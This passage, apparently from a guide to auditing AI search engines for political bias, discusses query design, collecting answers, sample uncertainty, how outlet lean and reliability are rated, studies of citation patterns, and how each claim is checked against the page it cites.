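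The bigger difficulty is that "Trump on abortion" is not a right-wing way of asking about abortion. It is a question about Trump, and a left-wing reader might well type it. The headlines changed accordingly. Poudel and Weninger had GPT-4 sort them by type, and those about the issue itself made up 58.2% of the results for the bare topic, 39.4% with Biden's name and 35.7% with Trump's. Headlines about conflict and political strategy took up most of the difference. (The sorting is rough, since human coders often disagreed with one another about the same headlines.)

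This explains how the result can be consistent with that of Tang and colleagues, whose retrievers favoured documents on the query's own side. Tang and colleagues searched a balanced collection with queries that took opposing positions on the same subject, whereas Poudel and Weninger used queries that named a politician and searched whatever the press had published. Poudel and Weninger also tested conventional news search, so an AI search engine that rewrites the query might behave differently. Tang and colleagues' design is the better model for an auditor who wants to know how partisan wording affects the sources, because it keeps the subject the same and changes only the premise.

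Even then, two versions of a question will return different pages for reasons unrelated to politics. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the sources using *rank-biased overlap*, which measures how similar two ranked lists are on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. For AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.69 between two runs of an identical query and 0.49 after a trivial edit. It fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary Google results, and only from 0.52 to 0.50 for Gemini. The more the two source lists differed, the more the text of the answers did (a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews).

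If an auditor sends left and right versions of a question to AI Overviews and finds a source overlap of 0.5, that doesn't yet show that the political wording mattered, because changing a question mark can lower the overlap as much. The audit needs harmless rewordings of each question as a baseline, and a check that the left and right versions shift the sources in consistent directions over many topics.

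### Collecting the answers

Auditors can type questions into the public website or send them automatically through a programming interface (API). The website is what people use, but typing is slow. Because some companies forbid automated collection from their websites, Li and Sinnamon entered their 48 queries by hand in three systems every day for a week in June 2023, collecting 1,008 answers. An API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but auditors who use one may test a different product from the one the public sees.

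Grossman and colleagues checked whether automated collection gave results similar to searching by hand. They collected Google's results through SerpAPI, a service that submits searches and returns the results page as data. For 100 queries, they also searched by hand on one author's laptop, using a signed-in Chrome profile. The overlap between the AI Overviews collected by hand and those from SerpAPI was 0.67, the same as the overlap between two SerpAPI collections. The check didn't cover their Gemini answers, which came from Google's own API with web search switched on and no added instructions. The Gemini app may search and answer differently.

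Accounts and earlier conversations can influence an answer, so Li and Sinnamon used dummy accounts where a login was necessary, worked from different public computers on a university campus, left every setting at its default and opened a fresh session for each query. This isolates the effect of the question, but it also limits the audit to users with no history, so the audit would miss a search engine that adapts to its users' politics. Testing for that requires comparing profiles that have a planted history with profiles that have none.

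In Grossman and colleagues' tests, moving the search from Newark to Austin hardly changed the sources of AI Overviews, while switching from a phone to a desktop computer changed them noticeably. The researchers used general queries, but the answer to a question about "my senator" or a registration deadline depends on the state. In its study of election answers, ISD dealt with this by writing the state into the question, for ten states.

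The language of a question can affect whether it gets an answer. In the midterm audit, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

The date matters because companies change their products without notice. Over the whole midterm audit, social media received more citations than campaign websites (6% versus 4.6%). In October alone, campaign websites received about two and a half times as many as all social platforms combined. An auditor who tested ChatGPT in August and Gemini in October might mistake such a change for a difference between the two. Poudel and Weninger avoided this by sending each query to all three search engines at the same time. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*,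 Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can follow how AI systems affect politics.

An auditor needs to run each question several times, because a single run can't show whether a partisan citation turns up every time or one time in twenty. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave inconsistent responses to common voter questions ahead of the midterms.

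For every run, the auditor should save the exact question, the time, the product and model version, the full answer, the citations in order and, where the product shows them, its search queries. The auditor should also save the cited pages the same day, because publishers edit and delete them, and a correct citation can look wrong when checked against a later version of the page. The auditor should keep even the citations it doesn't plan to count. Bodnar mentioned that Grok often surfaced posts on X by pro-Russian influencers. His team's categories left these posts out, so its figures on Russian state media don't capture everything Grok showed.

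An audit should also record when no AI answer appears. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes Shir Weinbrand's study of more than 17,000 Australian results for political and news searches from spring 2025. Nearly half had an AI Overview. Some showed a notice that an overview was "not available for this search", most often when the search involved politicians or sensitive subjects. Google doesn't tell users whether it lacked reliable information, had a technical fault or chose not to answer.

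How an auditor counts refusals changes the result. If a search engine refuses 32 of 100 questions and cites a partisan site in 10 of its 68 answers, the rate is 10% of questions or 14.7% of answers. The first measure favors products that refuse more questions, so a comparison between products should give both.

### Three Google products, three sets of sources

Since Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, one might hope to audit one and apply the result to the other. Grossman and colleagues' main comparison rules this out. They sent their 11,500 queries to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash on December 7 and 8, 2025, and analysed the 7,439 for which the ordinary results, the AI Overview and Gemini all returned sources. They compared the sets of links with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of links that two sets share divided by the number of different links in both together:

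$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

| Sources compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overview and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary results, two runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overview, two runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 |

Each product returned about nine links per query, so a similarity of 0.11 means that an AI Overview and a Gemini answer to the same question typically shared about two links. Random variation between runs can't explain this low overlap. In repeated runs on a sample of 100 queries, even Gemini's links overlapped far more from one run to the next than they did with those in AI Overviews.

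Part of the difference comes from publishers' choices. Google lets websites block its Google-Extended crawler to keep their pages out of Gemini's answers while leaving them available to AI Overviews. The New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and 17 other popular publishers in the data had blocked it, and Gemini never cited any of them. Sites that block the crawler were also cited less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary search, though the reason isn't clear from the data.

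On the questions about politicians, AI Overviews drew more on large news outlets than ordinary search did, while Gemini relied more on Grokipedia and the fan-written wikis of Fandom. About half of all the sources had a credibility rating. Of those, 15.0% of Gemini's were rated medium or low, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 10.6% for ordinary results. On a thousand debate questions such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", about a third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Google has since replaced these models, so the figures may have changed, but an auditor still has to test each product separately.

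### How much 24 answers can show

NewsGuard's election audit gave each of seven chatbots 24 questions, and ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its answers. Another 24 questions of the same sort would probably have produced a somewhat different count. A *confidence interval* shows how much room this leaves. For $k$ citing answers out of $n$, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs between

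$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% | 51–85% |
| Copilot, Perplexity | 13 of 24 each | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 15–49% |

ChatGPT's interval is entirely above Grok's, so on these figures ChatGPT cited such sites more often than Grok. The audit doesn't show a clear difference between ChatGPT and Copilot or Perplexity, or between either of those and Grok. Claude, Gemini and Meta AI fall in between, with 12, 10 and 9 answers, and their order could easily change in a second audit.

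Even the gap between ChatGPT and Grok calls for some caution, because it is the largest among 21 pairs, and the largest gap in any set is partly due to chance. By a standard chi-squared test, counts at least this uneven would turn up about one time in ten if all seven chatbots had the same underlying rate. If every chatbot received the same questions, NewsGuard could run a more sensitive test by comparing the answers question by question.

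Collecting more answers narrows the confidence interval. ISD collected 400 per model in its ten-state study, and with that many, a rate of 70.8% would have an interval of about 66 to 75%. But collecting more answers doesn't correct for the choice of questions, and NewsGuard built its questions around twelve partisan sites.

Those twelve sites also make the sample smaller than it looks. Twenty-four questions about twelve sites come to two per site on average. If a chatbot's search ranks The Alaska Navigator highly for one question about the Alaska race, it will probably do so for the next one, so the second answer adds less information than a question about a different site would. With $m$ questions per site and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same site, $n$ answers are worth about

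$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. NewsGuard's correlation is unknown. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 24 answers would be worth 16, ChatGPT's interval would widen to 46–87% and Grok's to 13–54%, and the two would overlap. Asking the same 24 questions ten times over would not help much with this. It would show precisely how each chatbot handles those questions, but the answers would still concern only twelve sites.

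## Rating the lean and reliability of the cited sites

An auditor with a few thousand answers may have more than 20,000 cited pages to judge. Reading them all would take months, so most audits look up each website in a published set of ratings. This is quicker, but the results then depend on the rater's method and include the rater's mistakes.

### How raters score an outlet

Some ratings of a source's lean are based on people's judgement of what it publishes. AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. It relies on reviewers from across the political spectrum and on surveys in which readers rate articles without knowing who published them. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates outlets for lean and accuracy, uses seven groups, from far left to extreme right.

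Other ratings look at an outlet's audience. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used DomainDemo, a dataset that Yang helped to build. It draws on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registration records. It scores about 129,000 websites from −1, for sites that mostly Democrats share, to +1, for sites that mostly Republicans share. Scores of this type usually compare the two parties' rates of sharing. If a fraction $d$ of the Democrats and a fraction $r$ of the Republicans link to a site, its score is

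$$\frac{r-d}{r+d}.$$

Audience scores need no panel, so they can cover far more sites. Yang reports that DomainDemo's scores agree well with ratings from AllSides and MBFC. But an audience can lean left for reasons unrelated to an outlet's politics. For example, DomainDemo's scores put the music magazine Pitchfork, the joke catalogue Know Your Meme and the scientific publisher BioMed Central on the left.

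The best-known reliability ratings come from NewsGuard, the company behind the election audit described earlier. Its analysts judge a site on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, for a total of 100. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the US government, NewsGuard has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites. The score combines accuracy with openness, so an accurate site can lose points for not disclosing its owners. An auditor who cares only about accuracy would do better to use just the criterion on false information.

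MBFC grades factual accuracy from "very low" to "very high". Lin and colleagues (2023) merged its grades with NewsGuard's scores, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, and two lists compiled by fact-checkers and researchers. They used principal component analysis, which weights the ratings to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. This gave each of 11,520 sites one score between 0 and 1. Merging reduces the effect of a single rater's quirks, but it can't remove an error that all the raters share.

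The choice of rating scheme can reverse a finding. Minici and colleagues found that the outlets Claude cited were less factual than those in Google News when graded with MBFC, but more reliable when the same results were graded with the source list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The MBFC difference was small and only just statistically significant, so the safest reading is that Claude and Google News differed little in reliability.

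### The complaints about NewsGuard

In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a Republican who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of being part of a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) two months later, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He also said it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records from 2018 onward.

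NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, calling the agency's demand for records about its media ratings retaliation for its journalism. The FTC dropped the demand in April, after settlements that bar three advertising companies from using such ratings to direct clients' spending unless a client asks. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a judge then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and the company appealed. The appeals court heard the case on October 6.

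Most of this dispute is about how advertisers use the ratings. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes an investigation into whether advertisers and agencies agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising. Such an agreement could break competition law, but it would not make any score wrong. The "free pass" charge is the one that matters for an audit of AI search engines.

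The evidence on that charge is mostly selected scores. The New York Sun contrasts Fox News (69.5) and the conservative Daily Wire (57) with CNN (80) and the Washington Post (100), though the Sun, a conservative paper, also scores 100. In its complaint, NewsGuard cites pairs that go the other way, with Fox News scoring above MSNBC, the Washington Examiner above the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller above Daily Kos. NewsGuard rates thousands of outlets, so either side can find many such pairs.

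Studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, found that liberal outlets were more likely to receive high ratings, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the raters are unfair, because conservative outlets would also score lower on average if more of them published false stories or failed to correct errors. One could separate the two explanations by giving raters articles and correction records with the outlets' names removed and checking whether the gap persists.

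NewsGuard also notes that another advocacy group has accused it of favouring conservatives, and that a court dismissed a lawsuit by the left-leaning Consortium News over its low rating. Neither fact shows that the scores are even-handed, because a rater can anger both sides while treating one worse, and the court held that the ratings were protected opinion.

Auditors can't settle this argument, but they can repeat the analysis without NewsGuard's scores to see whether the result changes. Switching to Lin and colleagues' combined score isn't enough, because it includes NewsGuard's ratings. Publishing the full list of cited outlets also lets sceptical readers apply a different rating scheme.

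### What Yang found in 366,087 citations

Yang used questions from real users, which avoids some of the problems with invented ones. They came from Search Arena, a website where a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous AI search engines and picks the better one. Over seven weeks between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 websites. Yang identified 1,795 of the websites as news outlets, which received 9% of the citations.

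DomainDemo had lean scores for the outlets behind almost all of these news citations. Yang called an outlet left-leaning if its score was below −0.33, right-leaning if it was above 0.33, and centre otherwise. For reliability, Yang used Lin and colleagues' combined score and counted outlets above 0.5 as high quality. Those reliability scores covered about 81% of the news citations.

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google |
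|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Centre outlets | 85.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| High quality, among rated outlets | 96.2% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| The 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 28.5% | 31.9% |

(The paper's text gives the centre figures for Perplexity and Google the other way round, but the shares add up to 100% only in this order.)

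Models from the same company cited similar outlets, but the three companies differed considerably from one another. OpenAI's models relied heavily on the news agencies Reuters (22.8%) and the Associated Press (12.2%). The news site Google's models cited most, at 4.3%, belongs to the Times of India group and counts as low quality on the combined score.

Yang then checked whether the kinds of question people asked could explain the lean. In a regression on 9,098 English-language answers, the differences between companies remained after controlling for the user's country, the topic and the length of the answer. Questions about current news didn't draw significantly more left-leaning outlets than other questions did. Yang infers from this that the lean comes mostly from the search engines themselves.

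The data are weak evidence on that point because few of the questions were political. The main topics included AI models, share prices, diets, sports, song lyrics and battles between fictional characters. When Allaham and Diakopoulos later searched the same collection for a different study, they ended up with only 175 questions on American politics out of 11,185 distinct English questions. Yang's figures describe the outlets that AI search engines cite in general, and an engine could cite quite different ones when asked about abortion.

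The users' votes allowed Yang to test whether people prefer answers with particular sources. The analysis covered 1,534 pairs of answers in which both cited news and the user picked a winner. It used a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a user prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference in their features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}.$$

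Here $x$ lists features such as length, the share of left-leaning outlets and the share of high-quality ones, and $\beta$ gives the weight of each. Users tended to prefer longer answers. The weights for lean and quality were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Right-leaning citations were so rare that the test could hardly have detected a preference for or against them. Still, the result gives companies little reason to think that users will like an answer less if its sources mostly lean one way.

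### Where the centre ends

The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian all count as centre in Yang's data. The cutoff between left and centre is a score of −0.33, which on the formula above means that Democrats share a site at about twice the rate Republicans do. Panels draw the line elsewhere, and AllSides places many widely trusted American outlets on the left.

El País, Le Monde, Al Jazeera, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning. Their scores reflect which Americans share them, and Democrats may share more foreign news. Among the 20 outlets that each company's models cited most, foreign ones supply about two thirds of the left-leaning citations for OpenAI and about four fifths for Perplexity and Google. Part of the apparent liberal lean in the headline figures therefore comes from citations of foreign news. The top 20 cover only about 30% of the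 news citations for Perplexity and Google, so the foreign share may be different further down the list.

Reclassifying a single outlet near the cut-off can change how the companies rank. The Associated Press counts as centre. If a stricter cut-off moved it to the left, OpenAI's left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to 26.7%. Perplexity's would rise only to 24.5% and Google's to 28.3%, because they cite the agency much less. OpenAI would then rank between the other two instead of being clearly the least left-leaning, even though its answers would be the same.

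A stricter cut-off would also move some centre outlets to the right, perhaps including the Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail. An audit should therefore report the average score or the whole distribution, and repeat its counts at two or three cut-offs. The exact size of Yang's left-leaning share is not very informative because it depends on the cut-off. The scarcity of right-leaning outlets is a more robust result, since even a several-fold rise would leave them far behind left-leaning ones.

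### Bias, reliability or supply

Yang calls the pattern a "pronounced liberal bias", but it could also result from selecting sites for reliability. If an AI search engine favors sites with good reputations, and fewer right-leaning sites have them, it will seldom cite right-leaning sites even if political lean plays no part in the selection. The high quality scores in Yang's data fit this explanation, as does AI Overviews' tendency to cite well-rated sites. A conservative who distrusts the ratings will answer that selecting sites this way is itself politically biased.

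The lean in citations may also come from what is available to cite. Left-leaning and centre outlets may publish more on the subjects people ask about, or more that a search engine can read. Commercial agreements also affect what is available. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships, and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked them higher and gave them more space than the other systems did. The Financial Times, Time and Le Monde are partners, and all three are among OpenAI's ten or so most-cited outlets in Yang's data. If OpenAI happened to sign more left-leaning papers than right-leaning ones, its citations would lean left for that reason.

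Whether a list of sources counts as biased depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is an even split between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, though nobody has shown that an unbiased engine would cite them equally. All three companies are far from an even split. Excluding centrist outlets, right-leaning ones received 2% of OpenAI's citations, 3% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's.

Ordinary search is a more realistic baseline, and comparing against it gives a different result. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini's outlets were to the right of Google News's, Claude's were to the right by a smaller amount, and Gemini's were slightly to the left. This is compatible with Yang's study, in which OpenAI models from the same family as GPT-4o-Mini almost never cited a right-leaning outlet. Google News gave more prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than the chatbots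 did, and an engine that replaces them with Reuters and the Associated Press moves its average to the right without citing any right-leaning outlets.

Comparing the AI search engine with Google News shows how its lean differs from that of conventional search. The comparison can't show whether Google's selection is fair, and several earlier audits that Yang reviews found that Google's results also lean left.

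To tell the three explanations apart, an auditor needs to know which pages the engine could have cited. For each question, that means collecting the pages on the subject that were online and open to the engine at the time, from outlets of every lean, and rating their reliability. Let $s$ be the right-leaning share of all the partisan pages in this pool, $s_r$ the right-leaning share of the reliable ones, and $c$ the right-leaning share of the engine's partisan citations. The distance from an even split then breaks into parts:

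$$0.5 - c = (0.5 - s) + (s - s_r) + (s_r - c).$$

The first part comes from supply, the second comes from a preference for reliable sites, and the third is what neither explains. For example, Perplexity's $c$ is 5%. If 35% of the available partisan pages and 15% of the reliable ones leaned right (both numbers are invented), supply would account for 15 points of the 45-point gap and reliability for 20, leaving 10 unexplained.

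Some of the leftover part could be a real political preference, since models tend to favour left-leaning outlets in controlled tests that supply both sides. But some or all of it could instead come from extra citations to popular sites, relevant pages or business partners. The second part depends on the accuracy of the reliability ratings. If raters score right-leaning sites too harshly, the calculation will attribute some bias to differences in reliability, so the auditor should repeat it with several rating schemes.

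Yang had data on the pages that AI search engines cited, but not on the full set of pages they could have cited. The study therefore shows that these engines rarely cited right-leaning news sites in spring 2025, but it doesn't explain why.

### Counting who gets mentioned

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted which parties and topics the results mentioned instead of rating the lean of the outlets, and got a result that seems to contradict Yang's. They reasoned that visibility can affect how people vote, whatever the tone.

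Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, researchers ran automated browsers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. The browsers entered neutral searches such as "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for european elections 2024?" into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers then identified every party, politician or political group named in a headline or web address and placed each in one of five categories, from the radical left to the radical right.

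The radical right received more mentions than any other group on all four search engines. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo it received more than all the others together. Damião and colleagues compared Google's mentions with three baselines, and subtracted each from the radical right's share:

| Baseline | Radical right's excess on Google |
|---|---|
| Seats won in 2019 | +32 points |
| Seats projected by polls in 2024 | +30 points |
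| Mentions in popular news outlets | +17 points |

The drop from 30 to 17 points shows that the press gave the radical right about 13 points more than its polling warranted. Google passed on that excess and added to it.

How much it added is less certain. The press figures cover two months of headlines, while the searches took place in the final week and also returned Wikipedia pages and party websites. The European results come from only six search phrases and their translations, though Damião and colleagues allowed for this by treating the query as the unit of analysis. Their party groups raise the same difficulty as Yang's cut-offs. The "radical right" includes regionalist and religious parties. It also includes any mention of the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group of 23 parties, most but not all of them radical. A narrower definition would shrink the excess but probably not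 remove it.

In the United States, the team collected results in 15 counties before the November 2024 presidential election. The two parties received similar numbers of mentions, with a slight edge for the Republicans. The team also used two surveys of what mattered to voters to score each topic by the share of Republicans who cared about it minus the share of Democrats who did. On Google, 83% of the topic mentions concerned matters that Republicans cared about more. The share fell to 62% when the economy, which many voters of both parties care about, was excluded. The other three search engines were fairly balanced.

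Most of these findings concern conventional search, so for AI search engines they mainly describe the pages that may be retrieved. The study also included 205 chatbot answers. ChatGPT had no web access in the test, but Copilot did, and its mix of American topics resembled that of Bing, the search engine it draws on. That fits the idea that answers inherit the emphasis of the search results, but so few answers are only weak evidence. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls or past election results would suggest, but no more often than the press did.

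The two studies can both be right, because an outlet's lean is separate from the subject of its articles. Suppose the left-leaning *Lantern* runs ten articles warning about a far-right party, and an AI search engine cites all ten. An audit of source lean will show a strong tilt to the left, while an audit of mentions will show a strong tilt to the far right. The answer will probably be hostile to the party. Damião and colleagues didn't measure tone, and they acknowledge that many of the mentions they counted may have been negative or come from left-leaning sources.

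Partisan outlets write a lot about their opponents, so AI answers probably often cite a left-leaning outlet on a right-wing party, or the reverse. An auditor should therefore record the outlet's lean, the party or topic mentioned, and whether the text is favourable to it. If the auditor records only one of these, either side can use the same answers to support a complaint of bias.

### Pages written by machines

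Outlet ratings depend on the outlet having an editorial standard to rate. Many cited pages come from sites that no one has rated, and some have no human author. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how often AI search engines cite text that a language model wrote. They typed 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment into the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract.

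On political questions, flagged pages made up about 22% of the pages Copilot cited, 9% of Gemini's, and 5% each of ChatGPT's and Perplexity's. These percentages are out of all cited pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

The detector also misses some machine-written text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones that Allaham and Diakopoulos put together as a test. But when they gave it 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written articles, it passed 31% of them as human. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and never flagged a human author by mistake, the real figure would be

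$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 0.31} \approx 23\%.$$

That is a rough guess, because people may have written some of the 105 articles, and the cited pages include government and scientific sites that are very different from those seven.

Looking up domains would catch few of the pages flagged as machine-written. They were spread over 1,754 websites, two thirds of which had only one flagged page. The 25 most-cited websites, where a rater would probably start, accounted for 2.9% of the flagged pages. Others appeared on sites that also publish plenty of human writing, including Reddit and the Times of India, and a site-wide rating can't identify which pages there a machine wrote.

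Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate or slanted, and they stress that machine-written text isn't always poor. But such pages make it harder to find the cause of a slanted answer. If a slanted language model writes an article and an AI search engine summarises it, the slant counts as inherited even though it came from a language model, possibly the same one that wrote the answer.

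## Checking each claim against the page it cites

An auditor has to compare an answer with the text of the page it cites to catch cases where the answer misreports a reliable source, as the AI Overview about Barack Obama's religion did. Rating the cited sites won't catch this kind of error.

### From an answer to a set of labels

After saving the answer and its cited pages, the auditor splits the answer into *atomic claims*, single statements that can be checked separately. "The senate passed the bill in March by 21 votes to 19, and the governor will sign it" contains three: the senate passed the bill in March, the vote was 21 to 19, and the governor will sign it. A cited page may support two and contradict the third.

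Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she opposed it" becomes "Senator Reyes opposed the rent bill". It also has to keep any attribution, because a page that only quotes the governor supports "the governor said crime had doubled" but not "crime had doubled".

The auditor next matches claims to citations, either narrowly or broadly. Narrow matching compares a claim only with the pages linked beside it, so it tests what a reader who clicks the link will find. Broad matching is less strict because a claim passes if any page cited in the answer supports it.

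The auditor then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the page. Claims whose page the auditor couldn't read get a fourth label, so that they don't count as errors by the search engine.

Checking an answer this way takes a person several minutes, so large audits use a judge model to split answers into claims and label them. Human coders should then label a sample of the same claims without seeing the model's labels. How much anyone can trust the result depends on how many claims the coders check and which kinds.

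### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures for this check. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims about the world}}.$$

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. If $T_f$ citations support their claim in full, $T_p$ supply a necessary part of the support, and the answer has $N$ citations altogether, then

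$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_f + T_p}{N}.$$

A citation counts towards $T_p$ only if the pages cited for a claim together support all of it and no single page does so alone. An engine could get high recall but very low precision by citing every page on the web for every sentence, or perfect precision but low recall by citing one sentence correctly and leaving the rest uncited.

Here is an invented answer about a state rent bill. The *Lantern* leans left, the *Gazette* is in the centre and the *Courier* leans right.

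| Claim | Cited | What the cited pages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bill caps yearly rent rises at 5% | Bill text | The same figure | Supported |
| 2. It exempts buildings under 15 years old | Bill text | An exemption for those under 10 | Contradicted |
| 3. The state senate passed it in March | *Gazette* | The same month | Supported |
| 4. The vote was 21 to 19 | *Gazette*, *Lantern* | The count, in both | Supported |
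| 5. It would cover 400,000 tenants | *Lantern* | The same figure | Supported |
| 6. Over five years, rents rose twice as fast as wages | *Lantern*, *Gazette* | Rents up 30% in one, wages up 15% in the other | Supported by the two together |
| 7. The governor will sign it | *Gazette* | Nothing on the governor's plans | Not addressed |
| 8. Three other states have such caps | None | – | No citation |
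| 9. The cap would halt new construction | *Courier* | A landlords' group predicting this | Supported only as an opinion |
| 10. Landlords gave $2 million to the bill's opponents | *Lantern* | The same figure | Supported |

Six of the ten claims pass, so recall is 60%. The answer has 11 citations, of which 8 support their claims, so precision is 73%. Claim 8 has no citation, so it lowers recall without affecting precision. If the *Lantern* article mentions the three other states, broad matching would pass claim 8 and raise recall to 70%, even though readers would have no link to follow for that claim.

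Liu and colleagues checked whole sentences instead of atomic claims. In early 2023, their 34 annotators evaluated answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, each of which had received 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

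Of the four engines, all now long out of date, Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines with precise citations stayed close to the wording of the pages they cited, even when those pages didn't quite answer the question. With only four engines, the pattern could be chance, but it suggests that an auditor can't rely on readers' satisfaction as a sign that citations are accurate.

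### What the check found in AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery applied a similar procedure to Google's AI Overviews on a much larger scale. Their 40 days of trending searches in spring 2026 produced 7,583 overviews. The judge model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the overviews into claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited, so this was broad matching. For 98,020 claims the results were:

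| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | 2.7% |
| Not addressed | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported. Xu and colleagues report conflicts and contradictions together, at 4.1%, but a political audit should count the conflicts separately. If a left-leaning page and a right-leaning page give different figures for the cost of a bill, an answer that states one of them as fact takes a side in a dispute between its own sources.

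The 7.0% is the share of claims missing from the text the researchers could retrieve, which was incomplete. They didn't download posts from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which supplied about 14% of the citations. More than half of the claims marked as contradicted or not addressed came from overviews that cited at least one such post. If the posts supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true figure is probably well above 5.3%, provided the judge model didn't pass many claims it should have failed.

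Google showed an overview for 7.5% of the political searches, just over half the overall rate. About 6.4% of the claims in those overviews were unsupported, which is below average. Only health had a lower rate, at 5.2%.

This is mildly reassuring, but it rests on 162 overviews. Google may also withhold overviews from the political searches it would handle worst, in which case the ones that appear cover easier searches. More than half of the overviews were about sports and entertainment, so the 11.0% reflects those topics more than elections.

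The judge model's instructions for splitting answers into claims were to leave out opinions, value judgements, advice and speculation, since these aren't checkable facts. If an overview called a law a disaster, that word probably wouldn't be checked. An auditor looking for political slant should save such phrases in a separate list.

### How far to trust the judge

Two annotators relabelled 100 of the judge model's verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels. They agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of conflict, contradiction or omission, so the judge's flags were almost certainly correct.

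The test is weaker on claims the judge passed. The judge was too generous in one of the 20 "directly supported" verdicts checked and one of the 20 "vaguely supported" ones. The "directly supported" label covers 82,933 claims. If the error there concerned a claim that no page supported, and 5% of all claims with that label were like it, another 4% of all claims would be unsupported, bringing the total to about 15%. Because only 20 of these verdicts were checked, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 24%. At 24%, nearly a third of all claims would be unsupported.

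The mistake may not have affected the total, which stays at 11.0% if the annotators only moved a claim from "directly" to "vaguely" supported. But a sample like this can't give a tight upper limit. Checking 400 passed claims and finding the same 5% error rate would narrow the interval to about 3–8%.

The annotators also checked how well the model had extracted claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims it produced were badly formed, but it missed 273 facts, about one in six. If the missed facts were harder to support than the others, the audit understates the share of unsupported claims.

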